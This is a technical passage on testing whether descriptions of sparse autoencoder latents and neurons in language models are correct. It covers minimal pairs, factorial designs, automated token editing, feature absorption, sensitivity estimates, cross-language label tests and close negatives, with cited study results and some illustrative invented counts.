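Templeton and colleagues tested two of their Claude 3 Sonnet latents on inputs they wrote by hand. They began with a small Python function that adds two arguments but contains a misspelt variable, "rihgt". Latent 1M/1013764 was active almost continuously on encountering it. This fits several descriptions, and they wrote further inputs to choose between them:

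| Input | Latent 1M/1013764 | Description that the result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Similar bugs in C and Scheme | Active | "Bugs in Python" |
| Typos in English prose | Inactive | "Typos" |
| Division by zero, and invalid input in a function call | Active | "Typos in code" |

They concluded that the latent represents many kinds of errors in code. The examples from their dataset that activate it are consistent with this, and include a call to an undefined variable and a failed module import.

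A few hand-made cases are enough to reject a description. A reader of the first example could reasonably have proposed any of the three rejected descriptions, so ruling them out is progress. The cases are much weaker evidence for the description that remains. No counts or activation values were published for these tests, so we don't know how many typos in prose were tested or how large the difference was. The prose examples also differ from the Python function in almost every way, so they can't show which difference turned the latent off. It might be the absence of code, or that a typo in prose doesn't make anything fail.

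The tests also leave some other explanations open. Several dataset examples contain names that refer to failure, such as "thisFunctionCrashes" and "hahahaICrash", so the latent might respond to deliberate errors as well as accidental ones. It doesn't respond only to words about failure, because it also responds to "rihgt". Templeton and colleagues say they haven't shown that the latent covers all kinds of errors, and they suspect that many other features represent different kinds. The tests therefore support "errors in code" as a rough summary of what activates the latent, but not as a sufficient condition. Templeton and colleagues also clamped the latent, but this tests its effect on the model's output rather than what activates it.

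The tests of latent 1M/697189 come closer to minimal pairs. This latent is active on names of functions that add numbers. It is active on "bar" when the code defines "bar" to add, and inactive when the code defines "bar" to multiply. The name is the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. Templeton and colleagues then had "bar" call another function instead of doing the arithmetic. The latent was active when "bar" called "foo", which adds, and inactive when it called "goo", which multiplies. So the addition doesn't have to be inside the definition of "bar".

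The next edits would separate the operation from the symbol. One could use a plus sign to join two pieces of text, add numbers with "sum" instead of a plus sign, or write a function called "add" that multiplies. If the latent is active when the plus sign joins text, "addition" is too narrow or the symbol matters. If it is inactive on the "sum" version, the plus sign may be necessary after all.

### Testing two properties together

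Editing one property at a time can give the wrong answer when a feature depends on two. Suppose a feature is active if A or B is present, and the input contains both. Removing either one leaves the feature active because the other is still there, so the tester concludes that neither matters. Now suppose the feature needs both A and B. Removing A turns it off, and a tester who stops there reports that the feature responds to A. Another tester who adds A to an input without B sees no change and reports that A is irrelevant.

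A two-by-two factorial design avoids this by testing every combination: neither property, A alone, B alone, and both. For example, the variable "rihgt" is both misspelt and undefined, since the function's parameter is called "right". Correcting the spelling removes both properties at once, so comparing the original with the corrected version can't separate their effects. The tester can misspell the parameter the same way, which makes "rihgt" misspelt but defined, and can rename the parameter to "other", which makes a correctly spelt "right" undefined.

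The activations in this table are invented. The last three columns show the results we would expect under three different descriptions.

| Parameter | Name used in the body | Misspelt? | Undefined? | If either is enough | If it needs both | If only "undefined" matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rihgt | rihgt | Yes | No | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| other | right | No | Yes | 6 | 0 | 6 |
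| right | rihgt | Yes | Yes | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The top and bottom rows are the same under all three descriptions, and these are the two rows that the obvious pair compares. The middle rows are the ones that differ. We can summarise the pattern with the interaction, which measures how far the effect of one property depends on the other:

interaction = a(both) − a(A only) − a(B only) + a(neither)

This is 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6 if either property is enough, 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +6 if the feature needs both, and 6 − 0 − 6 + 0 = 0 if only "undefined" matters. It is also 0 if each property adds its own fixed amount to the activation. The tester computes it for each carrier and then averages the results. Because it combines four noisy measurements instead of two, estimating it as precisely as a simple difference takes about twice as many carriers, if the noise in the four measurements is independent and equal.

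Whether one property is enough to activate a feature or both are needed can depend on the threshold. Suppose properties A and B each add 3 to the sum that a latent's encoder computes before the ReLU, and the sum is −2 with neither. The sums for neither, A alone, B alone and both are −2, 1, 1 and 4, so the activations are 0, 1, 1 and 4. Either property is enough at a threshold of 0, but both are needed at a threshold of 3. The interaction is +2 for the activations and 0 for the sums, so the apparent interaction comes entirely from the ReLU. A claim about when the feature is active should use the on-off pattern at the stated threshold, while a claim about how the network combines the properties should use the sums, which are easy to record.

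Factorial tests of SAE latents are still uncommon. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, ran one using text that was either formal or informal and either emotional or neutral. He studied latents that an additional SAE found in a component trained to capture combinations of features in OpenLLaMA-3B. Of 7,500 such latents, latent 4022 had the activations that differed most across the four conditions (F = 26.72, p = 2.85 × 10⁻⁹). This is strong evidence that the conditions matter, even after correcting for picking the best of 7,500. But this result only shows that activations differ somewhere among the four groups, not that formality changes the effect of emotion. Claflin does report an interaction between formality and emotion (F = 5.06, p = 0.027), but it concerns the model's output when he clamps the latent, so it isn't evidence about which inputs activate the latent.

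Solinsky and Pakhomov studied a latent, 4:mlp:961, that strongly promoted plural verbs when they set it to a high value. They then recorded its activations without this intervention on sentences with two nouns, such as "the man that the dogs see", and sorted them by whether each noun was singular or plural. The latent's activation depended on the number of the noun inside the relative clause, here "dogs", and not on the number of the main subject. A tester who always made both nouns singular or both plural would have missed this, because either noun could have explained the activation.

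The number of combinations doubles with each property, so five properties need 32 versions of every carrier. A practical compromise is to start with single edits, removing properties from active carriers and adding them to inactive ones, and then use factorial designs for the few properties whose results look inconsistent. If no single removal turns the feature off, either of two properties may be enough to keep it active, and the tester should try removing properties in pairs.

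### Automating the edits

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, automated much of this procedure for neurons. They worked with a six-layer language model with 3,072 neurons in each layer, and began with the 20 training excerpts that activate each neuron most strongly. Half of the excerpts went into building a description and half into testing it. For each excerpt used in building, the method goes through these steps:

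1. Find the token with the highest activation, called the pivot.
2. Start from the pivot alone and add the preceding tokens one by one, until the activation is at least half of its original value. Discard everything earlier.
3. Replace each remaining token in turn with padding, and measure how much the activation at the pivot falls.
4. Replace each important token with likely alternatives from DistilBERT, a small language model that predicts missing words. Keep the new versions that retain at least half of the activation.

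A token's importance is 1 − a(with padding) / a(original). (The paper prints the fraction upside down, but its explanation makes the intended formula clear.) A token scores 1 if padding it turns the neuron off completely, and 0 if padding it makes no difference.

The method then joins the surviving strings into a graph. One graph shows a neuron that activates on "except" when it follows any of a set of other tokens. Another neuron, in the model's fifth layer, depends on "category: reptiles" and on an earlier "idae", the ending of scientific names such as Gekkonidae. The number of tokens between the two can vary. As the method adds back context, the activation jumps each time the added text includes another "idae".

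A graph can predict where its neuron will be active, so Foote and colleagues could measure how accurate those predictions are. They compared the graphs with two lookup tables built from the same excerpts. One records which tokens ever activated the neuron and ignores context, and the other also requires the same five preceding tokens. They counted a neuron as active when its activation was above half of its maximum. Like Huang and colleagues, they use "recall" for the measure labelled precision in the table below, and "precision" for the one labelled sensitivity.

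| Method | Precision, first layer | Sensitivity, first layer | Precision, last layer | Sensitivity, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Token alone | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Token and five before it | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.86 |

The graphs' conditions are much more specific than a list of tokens and still cover most activations, but in the last layer, most of the graphs' predictions are wrong. Foote and colleagues attribute this to later neurons responding to more abstract patterns over longer contexts, which ten excerpts and exact token matches can't capture. The true sensitivity may be even lower than the table suggests, because all of the test excerpts come from the neuron's top 20, so the count leaves out ordinary text that matches a graph but doesn't activate the neuron.

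Because the method changes one token at a time, it can also miss a word that matters. If a context contains the word twice and either copy is enough to activate the neuron, padding each copy in turn has no effect, so both look unimportant. The method does better when the alternatives occur in separate excerpts. One neuron's graph has three disconnected parts, for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase. Each excerpt contains only one of the phrases, so the method finds all three and the graph correctly shows them as alternatives.

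Pruning to half of the original activation can also hide a condition. It may remove a token that accounts for 40% of the activation, and the later steps never test that token. But building graphs for all 18,432 neurons took only about 48 hours on one small graphics processor, so someone could rerun the process with a stricter cutoff for the neurons that matter.

### Minimal pairs for grammar

Researchers have applied minimal pairs to SAE latents most systematically in grammar, because linguists have long used them. Jing and colleagues cover 99 grammatical phenomena in English and 46 in Chinese. For each phenomenon, they and a group of volunteers wrote five sentence pairs by hand, used language models to expand the set to 50, then edited and reviewed the results. They ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B and looked for latents in all 32 layers.

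For each latent, they first average the paired differences and keep the latents with the largest effects. They then choose a threshold and compute two probabilities:

PN = P(inactive without the phenomenon, given active with it)

PS = P(active with the phenomenon, given inactive without it)

PN is the probability of necessity and PS is the probability of sufficiency. Suppose that in 50 pairs (the counts are invented), removing the phenomenon turns the latent off in 36 and on in 1, while the latent stays active in 9 and inactive in 4. Then PN is 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.80 and PS is 36 / (36 + 4) = 0.90. Together they are more informative than the share of pairs where the latent turns off (36 / 50 = 0.72), because they separate pairs where it stays active from pairs where it stays inactive.

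PN measures necessity only on sentences that contain the phenomenon, so a latent with a PN of 1 could still be active on plenty of text that lacks the phenomenon. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also uses minimal pairs, but it uses "necessity" in Khera's causal sense, where a component is necessary if the model needs it to predict the right verb.

Jing and colleagues rank latents by the harmonic mean of PN and PS, which is low if either one is low, and have GPT-4o examine the top ten. For the latents it selects, the average PN ranges from 0.70 for Chinese morphology to 0.90 for Chinese syntax, and the average PS from 0.61 to 0.84. These figures are probably too high, because the study uses the same 50 pairs both to choose the best latents and to score them. Scoring the chosen latents on new pairs would fix this. The study also counts a latent as active when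 its value is at or above its median activation over the full corpus. If a latent is zero on more than half of the corpus, its median is zero and every sentence counts as active. A positive threshold, such as the median of the nonzero activations, would avoid this.

They also test three of the phenomena against similar constructions. The latent for the past tense is active on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the 80 sentences for each of the endings "-er", "-ing", "-less" and "-ness". Latents for intransitive verbs and for contrast between clauses are active on 74 and 76 of 80 sentences, and on none of their controls. With no activations in 80 sentences, the true rate is probably below 4%. But none of the four endings looks much like "-ed", so we still don't know what the past-tense latent does with "a painted door", where the same ending makes an adjective. Three linguists also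 reviewed 290 of GPT-4o's judgements about latents and agreed with 279 of them.

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for latents that respond to ungrammaticality itself, a more ambitious goal, and had less success. They used BLiMP, a standard set of English sentence pairs that differ by one word, which makes one sentence ungrammatical. In six models, they ranked latents by how much more active each was on the ungrammatical sentences, averaged over pairs and tokens, and then set the top-ranked latents to zero. If these latents detected violations, zeroing them should have made the ungrammatical sentences more probable without affecting the grammatical ones.

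Removing latents usually affected both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the top 15 latents raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23. Removing randomly chosen latents lowered both by about 0.02. Across 13 phenomena and six models, only one phenomenon in GPT-2 passed all the criteria with statistical significance.

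The ranking may be part of the reason, because it uses only the difference between average activations. A latent that averages 10.0 on ungrammatical sentences and 9.5 on grammatical ones gets the same score, 0.5, as a latent that averages 0.5 and 0. The first is active on nearly everything, while the second could be a real detector. The procedure above records both activations to distinguish such cases. Averaging over token positions adds another problem if the replacement word has a different number of tokens, because the later positions no longer line up.

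Solinsky and Pakhomov use Cliff's delta, which is less vulnerable to this. They compare every plural sentence with every singular one. The delta is the share of comparisons in which the plural sentence has the higher activation, minus the share in which the singular one does. If a latent has a delta of 1, its activation is higher on every plural sentence than on any singular one, so a single threshold can separate the two groups perfectly.

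Cliff's delta ignores which sentences are paired, so it can miss a consistent effect. Suppose a latent's activations are 1, 4 and 7 on three singular sentences, and 2, 5 and 8 on their plural partners. The plural is higher by 1 in every pair, which suggests that grammatical number affects the latent. But delta is only 0.33, because activations vary much more between pairs than within them. Paired differences are therefore better for finding out what the latent depends on, while delta is better for judging whether it can detect plurals in new text, a task for which this latent would be almost useless.

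## Finding and recording inputs that leave the feature inactive

Most edits in the previous section start from an input that activates the feature. A tester who only edits such inputs will miss inputs that fit the description but never activated the feature. These are the inputs in cell C of the table of counts, and sensitivity depends on them. They don't appear in any list of activations, so the tester has to write them or search a corpus for them, and then work out why the feature was inactive.

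### Wrong description or incomplete feature

When a feature stays inactive on an input that fits its description, the description may be wrong, or the feature may fail to activate on part of its pattern. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a method for training a language model to describe SAE latents, gives two examples of wrong descriptions. Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each latent of many public SAEs, labels latent 1943 as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label don't activate it at all, while texts about the Dart programming language activate it strongly. Latent 31936 had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. In both cases a narrower description removes the misses, so they give no reason to think the latent is faulty.

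But narrowing can remove any miss. A latent that is active on every word that starts with S except "short" has perfect sensitivity to exactly that description, which could be a strange pattern or a simple pattern with a gap. To call it a gap, we need other evidence that the model treats "short" like the other S-words. Several checks can help:

| Check | Suggests a wrong description | Suggests a feature with gaps |
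|---|---|---|
| Narrow the description and test it on new inputs | The misses disappear and the description stays simple | The description needs a list of exceptions |
| Write new texts from the activating examples, without using the description | The feature is active on nearly all of them | The feature is inactive on many texts that people can't tell from real examples |
| Train a classifier for the described property on the model's activations | The classifier's direction differs from the feature's | The directions are close, and the classifier detects the property in the missed inputs |

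The Arabic-script latent's misses look like gaps by these standards, because other latents respond to the prefix and the halves of characters that it misses.

### Measuring sensitivity without a description

Tian and colleagues use the approach in the second row of the table. For each latent, they do the following:

1. Run the model and the SAE over 2 million tokens of text. Wherever the latent is active, save that token with the ten tokens before it and the ten after it.
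2. Choose 15 of these excerpts. Ten have the highest activations, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations.
3. Show the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts that keep what the excerpts share and vary where they vary.
4. Run 10 of the new texts through the model and the SAE. The latent's sensitivity is the share of them that activate it.

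For example, the language model wrote a list of ingredients for a watermelon sorbet from excerpts about the price of Densuke watermelons and Oklahoma's state vegetable. When Tian and colleagues added automated descriptions to the prompt, the new texts became less likely to activate the latents, probably because some descriptions were too general.

They applied this method to an SAE with about 1 million latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 passed their filters. They also gave each latent an interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can use a description of the latent to predict its activations on new text. Of the 1,347 latents that looked easy to interpret, with scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they were inactive on at least half of the texts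 that should have activated them. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

Ten texts give only a rough estimate for a single latent, so some of the 82 could have scored low by chance. If every latent had a true sensitivity of 0.86, about the average for SAEs of this size, we would expect around 10 of the 1,347 to score 0.5 or less, and none to score 0.2 or less. This calculation assumes the ten texts are independent, and they aren't quite, because they come from one query, but chance is still unlikely to explain most of the 82.

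The new texts might instead have failed to activate a latent because they were poor imitations. Tian and colleagues checked this by showing raters several activating excerpts and one more text, without saying where that text came from. It was either another real excerpt, a text written for a different latent, or a text that had failed to activate this latent. The raters called 79% of the 62 failed texts "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, compared with 83% of the 24 real excerpts. They called all 16 texts for other latents "weakly related" or "unrelated".

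This is good evidence that most of the failed texts weren't obviously off topic. The comparison with real excerpts is less precise, because 83% of 24 is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 95%. People may also overlook what the latent depends on. If a latent activates only if there is a particular spelling, or a particular token before the highlighted one, two texts can look equivalent to a reader when only one meets the condition. Minimal pairs, described in the previous section, can test for this if they start from a failed text and change one property at a time to make it more like a real excerpt.

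Some texts also fail to activate the latent because the target word comes too early. In about 30% of the generated texts, the target word had five or fewer tokens before it, and failures were more common in these texts. Eight latents had an interpretability score above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the texts may have failed because they opened with the target words. A tester could check this by adding a neutral sentence to the start of each failed text and running it again.

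Sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs (those with more latents). In Gemma Scope, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about 1 million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of smaller SAE. The trend remained after they reweighted the latents to account for the different mix of rare and common latents in wider SAEs.

### What the filters removed

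Those averages describe only the latents that passed two filters. A latent needed at least 15 activating excerpts in the 2 million tokens, which excludes latents that rarely activate. It also had to stay active on at least 90% of its excerpts after they were cut to about 21 tokens. Without the second filter, a latent that needs a long context would look insensitive only because the texts were short.

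The second filter removed 51% of the latents it was applied to in the SAEs with 65,000 latents, and 79% in those with 1 million. So the average of about 0.86 for the widest SAEs covers about a fifth of the latents, probably the simpler ones. If we assume nothing about the removed latents, the average over all of them could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.97. Tian and colleagues report that filtering raised the average sensitivity in the smaller SAEs from 0.83 to 0.98.

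The comparison between widths has a similar problem, because it compares the simplest half of one dictionary with the simplest fifth of another. If the excluded latents are less sensitive, sensitivity declines more steeply with width than reported. Tian and colleagues found the same trend with other cutoffs, so the 90% cutoff isn't causing it. But we can infer little from these results about latents that respond to long passages, which may represent many of the abstract concepts people want to monitor.

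### Feature absorption

Low sensitivity sometimes has a known cause. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies latents that seem to detect the first letter of a word, chosen because a word's first letter is never in doubt. In one Gemma Scope SAE, latent 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S. It is inactive on "short", although the model can spell "short". Latent 1085, which is active on variants of "short", is active there instead.

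They then checked whether latent 1085 carries the missing information. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect an initial S from the model's activations, which gave them a direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085's decoder column points only slightly in that direction. Its cosine similarity is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short", latent 1085 is about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is, so it adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 usually does.

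Chanin and colleagues found that setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they first removed the S direction from latent 1085's decoder column. The model therefore does represent the initial S of "short", but the SAE assigns it to the latent for the word. They call this feature absorption, and in the terms of the table above, it is a gap in latent 6510.

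The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE would learn this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction f₁ and "short" as a direction f₂, both of length 1 and at right angles. Its activation is f₁ for most S-words and f₁ + f₂ for "short". Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and give the two latents these encoder rows and decoder columns:

w₁ = f₁ − δf₂, w₂ = f₂

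d₁ = f₁, d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

For an S-word other than "short", the latents' activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is f₁, which is correct. For "short", they are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

This is correct for every value of δ, so absorption does not increase the reconstruction error. But the total activation on "short" is 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent is inactive. If "short" occurs with probability p, full absorption reduces the average total activation by p.

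This version of the argument lets d₂ be longer than 1, which understates the activation. When every decoder column has length 1, as in Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, the second latent needs an activation of √(1 + δ²) to give the same reconstruction. Absorption then still lowers the penalty, but the total on "short" falls from 2 to √2 instead of from 2 to 1.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the argument by training a small SAE on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When a general feature occurred 25% of the time and a more specific one occurred 5% of the time, always alongside it, the latent for the general feature was inactive whenever the specific feature was present. It therefore missed a fifth of the general feature's occurrences, giving a sensitivity of 0.8.

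Absorption can also be partial. In an experiment that varied the strength of the general feature, its latent had an activation of 1.00 on the general feature alone, but only 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. With both present, the activation fell to 0.12 when the general feature was slightly weaker, and to 0 when it was weaker still. A tester would find one miss among the three combined inputs with a threshold of 0, but three with a threshold of 0.5. Recording the activation values, as well as whether they crossed the threshold, would reveal this gradual decline.

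### How common absorption is, and where to look for it

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues looked for words on which the probe correctly detects the first letter but all the main latents for that letter are inactive. They counted a case as absorption if another latent pointed slightly in the probe's direction and affected the answer much more than any other latent. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including SAEs for Llama and Qwen models and some that use TopK. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents per token.

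Their counts are probably too low, because they leave out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the missing information. They chose the cutoffs by inspecting examples, and the method doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already copied the first letter to a later position. Spelling is also an unusually clean test, because we can reliably list the cases a latent should cover. We have no equally reliable list for concepts such as deception, so we don't know how often their latents have similar gaps.

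We have a theoretical reason to expect such gaps wherever one concept includes another. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that no feature in an optimal sparse dictionary can be active only when another one is. A "labrador" feature that is active only alongside a "dog" feature breaks this rule. The rule can be satisfied if "dog" becomes "dog, but not a breed with its own feature". The result applies to an idealised dictionary without the limits of a real encoder, so it doesn't predict how large the gaps in a given SAE will be.

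Dorrell also tested an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on text like its training data, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loanwords was active whenever a latent for words meaning "as" or "like" was. A tester therefore can't assume that a gap found in one kind of text will appear in another, or that a latent without gaps in English has none in code.

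A random sample of S-words is a poor way to discover that absorption leaves the latent inactive on "short". If "short" makes up 1% of S-words, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of not containing it, and if it appears only once, the miss would look like noise. A better method is to list the common specific cases of the described pattern, especially those with latents of their own, and test each one several times. If the latent stays inactive on a case every time and a more specific latent is active instead, absorption is the likely explanation.

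### Other reasons for a missing activation

In a TopK SAE, stronger latents can displace a weaker one. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied how often this makes latents drop out when someone rewords a text. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of k, and measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on its paraphrases. For rare latents, which they define as active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, the averages were:

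| What varied | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Sensitivity fell as k rose, while width made little difference. With a larger k, more latents have scores close to the cutoff, where a small change in wording can reorder them. Among the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

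This seems to conflict with the results of Tian and colleagues, who found lower sensitivity in wider SAEs and higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active latents per token. Their Gemma Scope SAEs are much wider and use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own fixed threshold, so whether a latent is active doesn't depend on how strongly the others activate. Rare latents are also hard to compare across values of k. At a width of 12,288, the average latent can be active on at most 0.26% of tokens when k is 32 and 1.04% when k is 128, so the "rare" group probably contains different kinds of latents in the two cases. Any of these differences may explain the disagreement, so neither result should be treated as a general law about SAEs.

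The tester can check the cause of a single missing activation by recording the latent's score before the TopK step. A positive score below the cutoff means that other latents displaced this one, while a score of zero or less means that the encoder did not respond. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also point out that some latents may encode wording by design. If a latent responds to "purchase" but not to a paraphrase that uses "buy", its inactivity is part of its pattern rather than a fault.

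Some gaps have a geometric cause. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in the model's activation space. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that such a latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate all the concept's instances from everything else. If the instances surround some non-instances, a single latent must either miss some instances or include some non-instances. Several latents together can sometimes match such a concept more closely.

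Combining patterns in one input can also turn latents off. In tests with artificial features, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that some latents active on single features became inactive when two features occurred together, while few unexpected latents became active. Ordinary text usually contains many patterns at once, so a tester who tries only short, simple examples of a pattern may overestimate how often the latent will be active on ordinary text.

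### The same content in another language, script or wording

If a latent's label describes a meaning, such as "Olympic athletes", readers will expect the latent to be active on text with that meaning in any language. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested such labels with Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script. A program can convert one script to the other letter by letter without loss, changing the script but not the language, wording or meaning.

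Karne took 300 sentences with professional translations into Serbian and Russian, and added paraphrases that native speakers checked and corrected. He ran them through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which latents were active at the last token. He measured the overlap between two texts as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on either. Averaged over all layers, the overlap was 0.73 for the same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script, 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 for the Serbian and Russian translations of a sentence. It was 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which share only their meaning, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Many latents therefore respond to something that survives translation.

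He then chose latents that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content. If these labels hold in general, the latents should also be active on the other versions of the same sentence. The miss rate is the share of cases in which they weren't:

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
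|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents failed to activate on Serbian sentences about four times as often as on English paraphrases. They also failed to activate on Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as on Latin script (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). One latent labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Even in English, rewording alone caused some failures, and paraphrasing can also turn off some "reasoning" features.

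The comparison between scripts is the strongest part of the study, because Karne used neither Serbian version to choose the latents. The comparison between languages is less fair, because he chose latents that were active on an English and a Russian version of each sentence, which gave other English and Russian versions an advantage. He therefore treats the size of the gap as an upper limit.

The miss rates are also based on only the last token, so a latent could be active on the skier's name in the middle of the Serbian sentence and still count as a miss. They therefore don't measure how often a monitor that reads every token would fail. Cyrillic text takes about 15% more tokens than the same text in Latin letters, which could also affect the results. Karne found that this difference explains only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts, but that check averages over all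 layers, and the gap in miss rates is largest in the late ones.

The latents were inactive more often on versions that probably had less training text. English makes up 40–45% of pages in recent snapshots of Common Crawl, Russian 6–7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%, probably with more Serbian text in Latin letters than in Cyrillic. This fits the idea that latents are less reliable on rarer forms, but the study didn't vary the training data or check which latents were active in place of the missing ones. A separate latent for Serbian text might have absorbed part of the meaning, in which case the model would still represent the content.

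These results don't show whether the problem lies in the labels or the latents. The labels usually fit the examples they came from, and two different labelling models gave nearly the same ratios between the scripts. Either way, the tester can correct the label by adding where it holds, as in "Olympic athletes, tested in English and Russian, less reliable in Serbian".

### Recording what was tried

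A claim that a feature is inactive on some kind of input means little unless the reader knows how many inputs the tester tried. Suppose a feature is active on seven of ten texts that fit its description. The observed sensitivity is 70%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. With 70 activations in 100 texts, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%.

When the feature is active on none of the inputs, the tester can report an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of no activations in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

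p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a feature is inactive on all 60 texts tried, its activation rate on such texts is probably below 5%, and if it is inactive on all 300, the rate is probably below 1%. The approximation behind these figures gives a limit of 30% for ten texts, where the exact limit is 26%. Likewise, a feature that is active on all ten texts could still be inactive on up to about a quarter of such texts.

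A record for the "starts with S" latent might look like this, with invented counts:

| Inputs tried | Active | 95% interval or limit | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-words drawn at random from a word list | 70 of 100 | 60% to 79% | Many of the misses are common words |
| "short" in 60 unrelated sentences | 0 of 60 | Below 5% | Latent 1085 active in all 60 |
| S-words in capitals | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | Too few to compare with other S-words |
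| Words with other first letters | 0 of 300 | Below 1% | Inactive, as the description predicts |

The latent is inactive throughout both the last row and the row for "short", but the last row fits the description and the row for "short" contradicts it. A list of inactive inputs alone would not show this difference. The record should also include the threshold, the token's position, the latent's score before any cutoff, and the inputs themselves, so that someone else can rerun them.

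As with minimal pairs, near-copies provide less evidence than independent texts. Suppose a tester writes ten paraphrases of each of ten sentences. If the results for paraphrases of the same sentence have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 texts provide only as much evidence as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18, independent ones. Karne had the same problem with latents that appeared in several sentences, so he calculated his intervals by resampling whole latents instead of single results. This made the intervals wider. A tester with many paraphrases can likewise resample the original sentences.

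Searching many groups of inputs for gaps can also turn up false gaps by chance. If a feature has a true sensitivity of 90% in every group and the tester tries ten inputs from each of 20 groups, there is about a 23% chance that at least one group will have six or fewer activations. The tester should therefore retest any gap on new inputs and also record the groups where the search found none.

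## Separating the feature from similar inputs and similar features

A description can account for every activation in a sample and still be wrong about similar inputs. If many of the pictures that activate a spiderweb neuron also contain a spider, "spider" will seem like a good label until someone tries pictures of spiders without webs. A description can also fail to distinguish similar features. For example, several latents in one dictionary can all fit the label "base64".

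### Why random negatives miss broad descriptions

To check whether a description is too broad, the tester needs inputs on which the feature is inactive. Random inputs are the easiest to get, but they rarely resemble the activating ones. The latent from the previous section responds to texts about the Dart programming language. Suppose someone describes it as "programming", and 2% of the corpus is about programming. The tester collects 100 texts that activate the latent and 100 random texts that don't. "Programming" fits all of the activating texts and about two of the random ones, so it sorts 99% of the texts correctly. The right description, "Dart", sorts 100% correctly, and a difference of one percentage point is easy to miss.

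If the tester replaces the random texts with 100 inactive texts about other programming languages, "programming" also fits all of them. It is therefore wrong about every one, and its accuracy drops to 50%, while "Dart" stays at 100%. These texts are called close negatives, and they separate the two descriptions.

The accuracy on close negatives depends on how the tester chose them, so it is a poor indicator of how often the description fails on ordinary text. The description "programming" wrongly predicts activation on 2% of random inactive texts and 100% of the close negatives, and readers need both numbers. Pooling the two sets would give an error rate that depends mostly on how many texts of each kind the tester collected.

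### Finding close negatives in text

Ma and colleagues search for close negative sentences by similarity, and report that testing with them exposes biases in existing methods of interpreting features. A basic version of such a search has four steps:

1. Use an embedding model to turn each text in the corpus into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
2. For each text that activates the feature, rank the inactive texts by their similarity to it.
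3. Keep the closest few and remove duplicates.
4. Check whether the description fits each of them.

A text that fits the description but doesn't activate the feature belongs in cell C of the table of counts. It suggests that the description is too broad, unless the feature has a gap in its coverage of the described concept.

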